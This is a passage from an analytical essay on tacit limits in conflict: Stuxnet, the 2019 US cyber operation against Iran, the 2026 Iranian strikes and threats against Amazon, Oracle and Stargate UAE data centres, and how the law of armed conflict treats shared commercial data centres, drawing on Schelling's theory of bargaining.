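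It is still uncertain when Iran understood what was happening. Security researchers outside the country identified Stuxnet in mid-2010, months after Iran had removed the centrifuges. Iran at first denied that Stuxnet had done any damage. On 23 November, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said that a virus had reached the nuclear sites more than a year earlier but that his staff had caught it in time. Six days later President Ahmadinejad conceded that it had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", the first time Iran admitted that code had affected them.

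Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with force. American prosecutors later accused hackers working for Iran of flooding US banks' websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013. Many analysts saw those attacks partly as retaliation for Stuxnet, although Iran was also under heavy financial sanctions.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Natanz, along with other nuclear sites. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during the war, and after the American strikes it fired on a US base in Qatar. Iran had responded very differently when the same plant was sabotaged by code. The comparison is far from exact, though, because the 2025 campaign did much more damage, killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists, and was public from the first hour.

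Writing about Stuxnet in 2013, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact. The later turn from code to bombs fits his argument. On this view, the attackers used code in 2009 because they feared how Iran would respond to bombing. By 2025 Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah, and bombing had become less risky. Iran had shown that it would tolerate more from code than from bombs, but this kept its enemies from bombing only while they had reason to fear its response.

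### The downed drone of June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it was over international waters. President Trump ordered strikes on three Iranian targets and then cancelled them. He said that killing as many as 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft (UPI, 2019). According to Axios (2019), he authorised a cyberattack at the same time.

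American news outlets carried the story within days but disagreed about the target. Yahoo News, which reported it first, said it was an Iranian spy group that tracks ships through the Strait of Hormuz. The New York Times and the Associated Press then reported an attack on the computers that control Iran's missiles and rockets. That August, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette carried a more detailed account from senior officials. They said the operation had wiped a database that the Revolutionary Guards used to choose oil tankers to attack, and had taken military communications offline. A defence official denied that it had affected missiles or air defences.

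Iran had more direct evidence, since its own systems had stopped working, but it would still have had to judge whether it had found all the damage. This mattered because an attack on missile computers is a natural first step before an air raid, and the United States had come within minutes of launching one. If Iran believed the reports about its missile computers, it could have seen the operation, which Washington had chosen as the milder option, as preparation for an air raid.

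Four days after the attack, Iran's communications minister wrote that the Americans "try hard" but had never carried out a successful attack. US officials said in August that Iranian hacking had continued at its usual rate, and that there had been no significant covert attacks on tankers since. The lull may show only that the Guards had lost the database they used to pick tankers, and it was short. In September, drones and missiles struck Saudi Arabia's largest oil-processing plant, and Washington blamed Iran.

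The two governments also exchanged clearer signals that week. Trump had said publicly that he was showing restraint because there were no casualties. An Iranian commander said that his forces had spared an American patrol aircraft flying near the drone with about 35 people aboard, and Trump said he appreciated it. Both governments could see a line between destroying machines and killing people. Iran may have stayed calm more because Trump cancelled the airstrike than because it saw a cyberattack as a lesser kind of attack.

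### Why hacked systems make poor signals

A spared target shows restraint only if the victim knows that the attacker could have hit it. Everyone knows that bombers can reach an airfield, but intruders usually keep secret whether they could shut down a power station. An intruder who proves that it spared a system will probably lose the ability to attack that system later, because defenders who learn how it got in can close the gap. Some American officials doubted that the 2019 operation had been worthwhile, because they lost a source of intelligence and revealed some of their methods to Iran.

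Some attackers give up secrecy to show restraint. In December 2023 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow, which Iran links to Israel, disabled most of Iran's petrol stations. It announced that it had warned the emergency services beforehand and had left some stations working although it could have disabled them all. That is a limit in Schelling's sense, but the group had to publicise the operation to convey it.

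Spying is also hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack, because an intruder who can read files or watch a control system can often delete the files or misuse the controls. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) warns that a state might mistake an enemy's intelligence gathering for preparation to attack, and strike first. The choice of target sometimes helps to tell them apart. In 2024 American agencies concluded that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon were preparing to disrupt water, power and transport systems in a future conflict, partly because those systems held little worth spying on. The choice of target would not help if the intruder were inside a company that trains AI models, because its computers hold secrets worth stealing and are also worth sabotaging.

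Malware may also spread further than its developers intend. Stuxnet had to travel on infected removable drives to reach Natanz, because the control systems there were not connected to the internet, and it later turned up on computers far outside Iran. Its developers had limited the harm by making it attack only when it found a particular configuration of equipment, so most infected machines suffered no damage. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russia, had no such check. It entered Ukraine through tax software in 2017 and paralysed companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. Unlike a stray bomb, which lands somewhere near its target, malware can reach third countries within hours, and victims there may not know that they were not the intended target.

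### When both sides keep the secret

Austin Carson, a political scientist, argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that secrecy can help enemies keep a conflict limited. In the Korean War, one of his cases, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American intelligence knew, but the US government kept quiet because the public might have demanded war with the Soviet Union if it had found out. The Soviet effort to hide the pilots was a sign that Moscow wanted to keep the war small. British and German commanders had similarly ignored isolated uses of gas.

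Lonergan argues in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* that secrecy and plausible deniability give leaders room to avoid escalating, and that the wish to protect intelligence sources makes them reluctant to use cyber operations aggressively. Iran's response to cyberattacks is consistent with this. Its government played down the damage in 2010 and denied any in 2019, which spared it a public demand for revenge, though wounded pride would have led to the same statements.

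Carson's mechanism depends on each government knowing what the other is doing while the public does not. Stuxnet did not meet that condition at first, because Iran seems not to have known about the attack, so the two governments had no shared secret to keep. The 2019 operation stopped meeting it once American officials spoke to reporters. Sabotage of a large commercial computing site might also fail to meet it, since thousands of customers would notice the outage.

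Silence is also easy to mistake for consent. Connable, Campbell and Madden (2016), in *Stretching and Exploiting Thresholds for High-Order War*, recall that Israel believed it had reached a tacit understanding with Egypt during the low-level fighting of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Egypt's 1973 invasion surprised Israel. Likewise, an attacker whose first ten intrusions go unanswered may conclude that the victim has accepted them, when in fact the victim has missed some and is preparing to respond to the rest.

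Most of the evidence that cyber operations rarely escalate comes from relatively calm periods. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations ease tensions in calm periods by giving leaders a way to act without killing anyone, but can have the opposite effect in an acute crisis. The results of the 2023 war game fit this argument. Among teams that had the cyber weapon and no weakness of their own, the share using it rose from 45 per cent in the first scenario to 82 per cent after the neighbour invaded.

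The risk is greatest where code could reach nuclear weapons. Schneider (2026) argues that this risk depends on how a country builds its networks. Routing a system through a few central hubs is efficient but gives an enemy a reason to attack them deliberately. Complex networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces risk accidental escalation, because an intruder trying to blind an air-defence radar may also cut off a missile base.

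## Government and commercial sites: the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres

Bombing a commercial data centre may disrupt more than the attacker intended, because a bank, a hospital and an army may all rent computing in the same building. An intrusion into a network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces carries a similar risk. A limit that allows attacks on government sites but spares commercial ones works only if both sides can tell the two apart. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 gave the first substantial evidence on whether they can.

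### The strikes from March to July

When the war started on 28 February, Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, the Amazon division that rents out computing over the internet. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls the strikes the first documented case of a military deliberately attacking commercial data centres.

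Amazon first said publicly that "objects" had struck a building and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. It did not mention drones until a post on the afternoon of 2 March, about 36 hours after the impact, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. In that post, Amazon said that two sites in the UAE had been "directly struck" and that a drone had come down close to its Bahrain site. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, leaves open whether that drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else.

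The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and Fortune (2026) reported that water from the firefighting caused further damage. People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Government bodies were also affected, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Most customers eventually restored their work in other regions. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

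US and Israeli forces also bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March in response to the Gulf strikes, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions physical attacks on Iran's digital infrastructure but names no sites.

A better documented strike came on 11 March, when a missile hit a building of the state-owned Bank Sepah. The Jerusalem Post called the building the bank's data centre and said the bank pays most of the salaries of Iran's armed forces and Revolutionary Guards. Iran International's headline was *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026), while Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) cited an Iranian news agency that called it an administrative building.

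An attacker could easily class Bank Sepah as a government target, since the state owns it and it pays soldiers. But Iran distinguished between military and economic targets, whoever owned them, and treated the strike as an attack on an economic one. Its military command announced that the enemy had given it "free rein" to hit American and Israeli banks and economic centres in the region, and warned people to stay a kilometre away from banks, according to AFP's *Iran military says will hit US, Israeli economic targets in region* (2026).

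Sharif University of Technology (2026) reports that an airstrike on 6 April destroyed its computing centre in Tehran, along with decades of research data. The centre supported Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The university's president said it had been training models in Persian for two years and served hundreds of companies. He concluded that the attackers did not want Iran to achieve AI technology.

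The attackers may have had other reasons for striking Sharif. Israel had said it would attack military infrastructure that it claimed was inside Iranian universities, and The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) notes that Western governments had sanctioned Sharif over alleged military and nuclear work. Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning* reported that neither attacker had given an official reason for hitting Iran's main universities. This strike came closer than any other in the war to an attack on a national AI project, yet the victim had to guess whether the target was the AI, the military or the university.

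The Revolutionary Guards claimed more in the Gulf than anyone else confirmed. On 2 April they said they had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations of Iranians. Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) quotes them calling it their first action against "espionage" firms, although they had also claimed the March strikes. According to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026), Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company after an Iranian attack but did not name the company, and the report of damage to Amazon's operations came from an unnamed source. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) says the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecoms company that manages Amazon systems there. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck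 Oracle data center in Dubai* reports that the Guards also claimed a hit on a data centre in Dubai linked to the American company Oracle, which Dubai's government denied.

In July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site again, this time with cruise missiles. Iran International's *IRGC says it struck Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reports that they called it retaliation for US strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) reports that the attack had no apparent effect on Amazon's services because the company had long since moved its customers elsewhere. At least one of the later attacks on Bahrain probably hit its target. In early March, Amazon had reported damage to a single site there, but Haranas writes that by September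 the damage extended across several zones and the whole region was offline.

The Guards gave a different reason each time: the sites' military role in March, assassinations in April, and a nuclear plant in July. Anyone trying to infer a limit from these statements could tell that Amazon was a target, but not what would lead the Guards to stop targeting it.

### Whether the sites held American military work

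No public evidence shows that the United States or any other belligerent used these sites for military work, though Iran had grounds for suspicion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and RUSI notes that Amazon hosts Maven, a system the US military uses to select targets. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) cites reports that American forces had used AI to help find and rank roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in the day before the drones struck. None of this shows which data centres the US military used.

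American rules make it less likely that the sites stored US military data. Cloud contractors must keep the Pentagon's data inside the United States, unless it is on the department's own premises or an authorised official approves another location. The Amazon sites were not on US bases, so storing the Pentagon's data there would have required that approval, and Just Security doubts that officials would have given it for classified data.

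If the US military used the Gulf data centres at all, it was more likely to run AI than to store files, according to Just Security. Armed forces that need quick answers from an AI system prefer to run it nearby because data takes time to travel.

Iran could have read the storage rule, but it could not have known whether an official had approved an exception. A rule like this can keep military data out of a foreign data centre without assuring an enemy that none is there.

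RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew who was using the sites. It suggests that Iran may have wanted to harm American companies and the Gulf states, disrupt everyday life, or send a message to supporters of US military power, with any damage to military computing as an added benefit. An attacker with those aims might choose a site because it is commercial.

### When a data centre becomes a military objective

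The law of armed conflict treats every object as either civilian or a military objective. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 protocol that defines a military objective, but lawyers consider its definition binding on them as customary law. An object meets the definition if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Whether a data centre qualifies usually depends on its use, meaning what it does now, and its purpose, meaning what somebody intends it to do later.

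A data centre that processes intelligence or runs military AI easily meets the first part. The Intercept (2026) suggests that server farms may now have the same status as bomb factories. Just Security's example of a site that would remain civilian is one that holds only personnel files on park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers.

Bank Sepah falls between these cases. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, the contribution need not be direct or proximate, so a military payroll might count. A study group of the International Law Association requires a closer link to the fighting, which a payroll might not have.

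The second part requires a concrete advantage, not a speculative one. Backups make this harder to judge, because work lost at one site may soon resume at another. UNIDIR holds that the assessment must ignore backups. Just Security agrees that a strike can offer a definite advantage despite them, but treats that advantage as small when the attacker weighs it against harm to civilians.

On Just Security's reading, a data centre can be a military objective only if it is in military use or somebody plans to use it that way. It doesn't qualify just because a company once trained a model there that the army now runs somewhere else. A site that trains the most advanced models could therefore matter more than any other to a country's position in AI and still be a civilian object.

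When in doubt, an attacker must presume that an object is civilian. Iranian state media said the March strikes were meant to identify what role the sites played in supporting the enemy. The presumption rules out that reason, because an attacker has to find out the role before striking.

Suppose the attacker does know that the armed forces rent 200 of the 10,000 servers in a building. On the prevailing view, the whole building is then a military objective. The attacker must still compare the military advantage with the expected harm to civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes damage to the other 9,800 servers.

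| Expected result of the strike | View of the United States and Israel | View of the International Committee of the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the 9,800 civilian servers | Does not count | Counts |
| Deaths of patients when a hospital loses its systems | Count | Count |
| People cannot open a banking app for a week | Does not count | Does not count |

American companies own much of the world's cloud infrastructure, yet the American reading of the law gives the civilian servers in a shared building the least protection. An enemy with good evidence of military use could cite the Pentagon's manual to justify striking such a building.

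Moffet and Travers take a stricter position, arguing that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate even if an army uses it, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They call the strikes on Amazon likely war crimes. Just Security agrees that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military role, present or planned, but declines to give a final verdict without knowing how they were used. The stricter argument seems too broad, because it would also rule out bombing a bridge that carries both army lorries and ambulances. Lawyers generally judge such attacks by weighing the harm rather than forbidding them outright.

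### Why an attacker cannot see who is inside

Cloud companies use software to divide one physical computer into several virtual ones, which they rent to different customers. They group their data centres into zones, and the zones into regions. Customers can keep copies of their files in more than one place, so that work can restart elsewhere if a building fails. After the March strikes, Amazon advised its customers to do this.

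Lawfare points out that military and civilian data may sit on the same equipment, separated only by access controls and other software. Those controls can stop one customer from reading another's files, but they do not help an attacker choose a target. RUSI adds that the large cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where they host each client's work. Even if a spy learned the location, it might be correct only until the work moved.

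Nothing on the outside of a data centre shows that an army has rented part of it, whereas a submarine captain in 1939 could at least look through his periscope for a gun on a freighter.

The victim also cannot easily recognise restraint. Suppose an attacker learned that one of eleven Amazon buildings held military work, bombed that one and spared the rest. A victim who knew nothing about the tenants would see only that the attacker had hit one commercial data centre out of eleven. That looks like a difference in degree, although the attacker chose the target by a difference in kind, its military use. According to RUSI, most governments do not know in detail which of their critical services depend on which sites, so they may not understand what an enemy has spared, even when those services are their own.

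### How much of the computing is commercial

Even if everyone could see who owned a site, a rule limiting attacks to government sites would leave most AI computing untouched. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies' share of the computing power in large AI systems had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in early 2025. About 75 per cent of the total was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The US government's strongest machine, El Capitan, had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

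Those figures are rough because the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. They are also more than a year old, and the companies' share has probably grown since. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, according to Haranas.

The split between government and commercial computing is less certain in China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all private companies, own large amounts of computing, but state-owned telecoms operators and local governments have also built AI data centres and rent them out to companies. If a data centre owned by a state telecoms operator counts as a government site, the limit would expose much more of China's computing than America's. The US might then propose the limit as neutral and China might reject it as one-sided, even if both could see exactly where it lay.

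An attacker who struck only government sites would achieve little. Suppose companies hold 80 per cent of a country's AI computing capacity, the government holds the rest, and an enemy destroys all of the government's share. If the companies' capacity doubles every year, it will reach the country's old total in about four months.

An attacker who wanted to slow a rival's AI work would therefore be under great pressure to cross the line. Sparing such a valuable target would be convincing evidence of restraint, so the victim would learn most from seeing the line kept in the kind of conflict where the attacker would find it hardest to keep.

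### Putting every data centre off limits

Sparing all data centres would avoid the problem of telling government sites from commercial ones. Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, argues for an international legal framework to protect data centres and seabed cables. A complete ban on attacking data centres would have some of the simplicity of "no gas", because an attacker would not need to know who rents the servers, and a single strike would break the ban.

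But few generals in the Second World War were keen to use gas, whereas an army today may badly want to hit the computers that help direct its enemy's air raids. James Shires, a security researcher interviewed by Euronews (2026), thought an agreement "unlikely" if opponents are willing to attack critical infrastructure of this kind. A complete ban would also give armies a reason to move as much of their work as possible into data centres. Hospitals raise the same problem, and they lose their legal protection if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, normally after a warning. A similar condition for data centres would require the attacker to know what is going on inside, and the ban was supposed to remove that difficulty.

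It is also unclear what counts as a data centre. News reports differed on whether the Bank Sepah building was one, and the Bahrain strike of April may have hit a telecoms company's headquarters that housed Amazon systems. Many ministries, universities and army bases have server rooms.

States have continued to attack data centres. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a group that studies the environmental effects of war, describes data centres as increasingly common targets. Russia and Ukraine have also attacked them, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications each has offered. These attacks do not rule out a ban, since armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War before Britain and Germany held back from it in the Second. But those governments had two decades of peace to establish the rule.

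### Separate and marked sites

Governments could instead make the distinction visible. The law already requires them to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attack. Just Security suggests that armed forces could stay out of civilian data centres altogether. South Korea's already do this by keeping sensitive defence documents and plans in a dedicated centre. Armed forces could also rent separate facilities from a commercial provider. Amazon already makes self-contained data centres that the Pentagon can deploy where it needs them. If neither option is practical, armed forces could at least avoid sharing a site with hospitals or banks.

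Moffet and Travers want full physical separation, and compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. Separation would be much easier to arrange before a war. Klonowska and Schmitt argue in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face later.

Separating military computing from commercial data centres leaves the armed forces with less computing power and makes them somewhat less safe. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it capabilities it could not get from state-owned data centres alone, and UNIDIR says that only commercial providers can currently manage the scale modern armed forces need. Moving military work into its own buildings also gives the enemy a shorter and more reliable list of targets. An army that does this exposes its own computers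 to protect the country's banks, which would make the separation more believable but also gives generals a reason to resist it.

The enemy would also have to believe that military and commercial data centres will stay separate. A government that loses its military data centres may rent replacements from Amazon or Alibaba. An attacker who expects this has a motive to hit the commercial sites early.

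Marking civilian sites would be cheaper. A provider could announce that it accepts no military customers in a certain region, paint a symbol on its roofs there and publish the locations. Publishing a location is not enough. When a former Sharif professor was accused of leaking the computing centre's coordinates, he pointed out that it was already on Google Maps. The mark would have to be a reliable sign that no military work runs inside, and Stratheia's *The Algorithm Has No Geneva Convention* notes that no mechanism exists to verify this. Independent auditors might check the provider's records, but Iran would have little reason to trust auditors chosen by Amazon, and Amazon's customers might not want them there.

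Some proposals would protect the buildings without signalling anything. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that analysts have discussed missile defences for data centres, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting them underground. Such defences may save the servers, but they could also make a commercial site look more military. British merchant ships faced the same problem in 1939, when the guns that protected them weakened their claim to be treated as civilian.

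Separation and marking help against an attacker who would prefer to hit only military computing, but they do nothing to stop one who wants to cause economic damage. If RUSI is right that Iran struck partly to hurt American companies and frighten investors away from the Gulf, proof that the Amazon sites were purely civilian might not have saved them.

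## Hardware and people: Iran's 2026 threats against technology companies

On 31 March 2026, a month after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres, the Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy technology companies' facilities and told the people inside to leave. Their statement suggested a distinction between hardware and people, which does not depend on who rents the servers. In a conflict over AI, an attacker that kept to this distinction would destroy a rival's computers but spare the researchers who use them.

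### One facility for each assassination

The Guards listed 18 companies, which they accused of helping to choose and track people for assassination. Most were American technology firms such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, but the list also included JPMorgan, Boeing and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IRGC Threatens 18 US Firms as Middle East Conflict Deepens* (2026) quotes the Guards' warning that, from 8 pm Tehran time on 1 April, these companies should expect "the destruction of their relevant units" for every assassination in Iran. The Guards advised employees to leave work at once and told people living within a kilometre of the companies' sites to leave too.

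The first attack broke these terms. By 3:37 pm Indian time on 1 April, *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services* (Kanchwala, 2026) had reported a missile strike on a building of the telecoms company Batelco. That was 1:37 pm in Tehran, more than six hours before the deadline. The building housed systems belonging to Amazon, which was not among the 18 companies.

On 2 April the Guards claimed strikes on Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai. Ynetnews' *Iran claims wave of strikes on US tech giants* reports that the Guards said they struck Amazon over the killing of a commander in the Basij militia, and Oracle over an attempt on the life of Kamal Kharrazi, a former foreign minister, which wounded him and killed his wife. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that Dubai's government denied the Oracle strike but later confirmed that debris from an interception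 had fallen on the front of Oracle's building, injuring no one.

The Guards seem to have followed a rule of one company site for each attack on a person, but an American official would still have had trouble working out its terms. A failed assassination counted as much as a successful one, and a company could be hit without being on the list. A "relevant unit" might be a sales office or a data centre worth billions of dollars. The Guards also called the Amazon strike their "first practical warning" and promised to punish the listed companies "much more severely" if the killings continued, according to The Express Tribune's *IRGC says 'attacked, destroyed' Amazon cloud computing centre in Bahrain* (2026). That threat complicates the one-for-one rule, because a penalty that grows each time has no obvious ceiling.

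### The threat to Stargate

A few days later, Iran threatened a particular site. Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a spokesman for Iran's military command, said in a video that Iran would retaliate if the United States carried out its threat to attack Iranian power plants. He promised "complete and utter annihilation" of power plants, energy infrastructure and communications technology in Israel, and of similar companies in the region with American shareholders. The video then showed Stargate UAE, an AI campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and other partners.

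The video came out on Friday 3 April, the date given on the social media post in Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens 'complete and utter annihilation' of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) and in The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Some accounts date it to 5 April, probably because it spread widely only that Sunday, as Particle News' *IRGC Threatens Abu Dhabi Stargate AI Hub Linked to US Tech Firms* notes.

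President Trump had threatened on 21 March to "obliterate" Iran's power plants unless Iran fully opened the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours. Iran first replied by threatening energy sites in the region, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 22, 2026* (2026). In the video, Zolfaghari extended that threat to computing.

Iran had not attacked the campus by 6 April, and Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) describes a ceasefire as already in place on 9 April, so neither side had much time to test these terms. After the US strikes on Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant in July, the Guards claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain, and no attack on Stargate seems to have followed. The Guards may have thought an unfinished plant did not meet the condition, or they may have found Bahrain easier to hit. An outsider cannot tell whether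 Iran was sparing Stargate or had never been ready to attack it.

The threat and the earlier strikes did affect the plans for the campus. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising the full 5-gigawatt project (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). A network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single campus of about 26 square kilometres, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), although Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the change. A network would be harder to destroy, but it would also make a poorer focal point, because none of its sites would be unique like the single giant campus or the one river on Schelling's map.

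### Answering in the same currency

Schelling thought that a reprisal communicates more when it resembles the offence. The resemblance helps the offender see which act brought the punishment. In the passages from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reprints, he mentions farmers who tie a dead chicken around the neck of the dog that killed it. Similarly, if Moscow restricted the travel of American diplomats, American officials first thought of restricting Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fishing or trade. Schelling called this a tendency "to keep things in the same currency".

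Some of Iran's reprisals in 2026 fit this description. Its military command said that the attacks of 2 April answered strikes on the country's two largest steel plants, according to Channels TV's *Iran Claims Strikes On UAE, Bahrain, Israel* (2026), and Xinhua lists two steel companies and an aluminium plant among the targets that the Guards claimed. In July, Iran struck a power and desalination plant in Kuwait. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026) judges that this was probably a response to an alleged American strike on an Iranian desalination plant the day before. The attacks and threats against data centres matched less well:

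| What Iran was answering | What Iran attacked or threatened | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Assassinations | Technology companies' facilities | Weak: property for lives |
| Strikes on steel plants | Steel and aluminium plants | Close |
| Threatened strikes on power plants | Power plants, energy sites and computing, including Stargate | Partial |
| Alleged strike on a desalination plant | A power and desalination plant | Close |
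| Strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant | Amazon's site in Bahrain | Partial: infrastructure of another class |

Attacking a data centre has little in common with killing a commander. The Guards tried to connect the two by arguing that the companies' technology had been used to pick the victims. Schelling gives a similar example from 1960, when Khrushchev complained about American U-2 spy flights and hinted that Soviet rockets might hit the bases the planes took off from. The link between a spy plane and its base is obvious, but no public evidence connects a data centre in Bahrain with a killing in Tehran. The resemblance also has to be clear to the enemy. When the United States retaliated against North Vietnam in 1964, American senators thought the response well judged, but Schelling pointed out that the North Vietnamese view of it mattered most.

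Schelling also wrote that a reprisal is in essence "an action that had been withheld", and that the attacker could go on withholding it if the other side kept to the bargain. Iran had been attacking Amazon since 1 March, a month before it offered to strike companies only in response to assassinations. The United States and Israel therefore had little reason to believe ending the assassinations would make data centres safe. Stargate was a better target to threaten because Iran had not yet attacked it.

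The Guards also gave a reason for the strikes other than reprisal. In a statement carried in TASS's *Iran targets Oracle data center in Dubai*, they said their response to the killing of Iranians would be aimed at "stopping the terror machine". If Iran wanted to disable the computers that it thought were choosing targets, it would have reason to continue for as long as they worked, whereas reprisals for assassinations could stop when the assassinations did.

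By the autumn, Iranian officials had largely given up on matching the punishment to the offence, and treated any new American strikes as grounds for attacking data centres. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened in October to attack American data centres and AI sites across the region if the United States attacked again, according to Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). Cook (2026) reports in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* that he repeated the threat to CNN on 30 November and predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century".

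*伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉* (文远, 2026) reports that Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, thinks Rezaei marked out a new class of strategic infrastructure rather than adding a few targets. A threat against a class is easier to recognise than a list that puts Tesla and JPMorgan beside Nvidia. It is a clear red line, but it does not tell Washington what Iran would leave alone once the fighting restarted.

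### How a victim could tell that people were spared

Warning people to leave gives the defenders time to prepare, so it is some evidence that an attacker does not want to kill them. But emptying offices also hurts the companies, so an attacker who did not care about deaths might issue the same warning. The Guards had also given several earlier warnings. Earlier in March they had told employees of American companies to leave areas they would "soon" attack, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran Guards threaten to target US companies in region, urge evacuations* (2026). On 27 March they told industrial firms to evacuate, according to Libnanews' *Iran’s IRGC tells US and Israeli industrial companies to evacuate* (2026).

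This advice would have been hard for anyone to follow for long, because a circle with a one-kilometre radius covers about three square kilometres and the 18 companies had sites in several countries. Someone at the Batelco building who trusted the 1 April deadline might have been at their desk when the missiles arrived.

The timing of an attack is also weak evidence that the attacker wanted to spare people. The first strikes on Amazon came before sunrise on a Sunday, as RUSI notes, when few office workers would have been nearby. But data centres run day and night, and darkness also helps to hide a drone. Suppose an attacker who wants to spare people strikes at night with probability 0.8, and one who does not care does so with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so a night strike would raise a victim's confidence that the attacker wanted to spare people from 50 to 57 per cent.

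A low death toll would not show whether an attacker had tried to spare people either. A working data centre needs few people to run it, so many attacks on one would kill nobody, whatever the attacker intended. The victim's own precautions can also save lives, regardless of the attacker's intent. When US-Israeli forces struck the Mobarakeh steel complex in Iran for a second time, its owners had already cut the number of people on site to a minimum. In a statement published by Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, the company said that a limited number of employees needed only outpatient treatment.

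An attack on Stargate would probably have been more dangerous, because building a campus of that size takes far more workers than running it. Waiting until a data centre is finished would put fewer people at risk, but an attacker who wants to keep a rival from using it has good reason to strike earlier.

Even a careful attacker will probably kill someone eventually. If each strike on a data centre had a 10 per cent chance of causing a death, one strike on each of the 18 companies would have an 85 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of causing at least one. The victim would then have to decide whether the death was an accident, as Hitler and Churchill did with stray bombs in 1940. An attacker could lower this risk by aiming at the cooling equipment or the power supply. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says in The Express Tribune's *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026) that losing either can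 take a whole facility offline. Damage confined to the cooling equipment would also show the attacker's aim more clearly than damage throughout the building.

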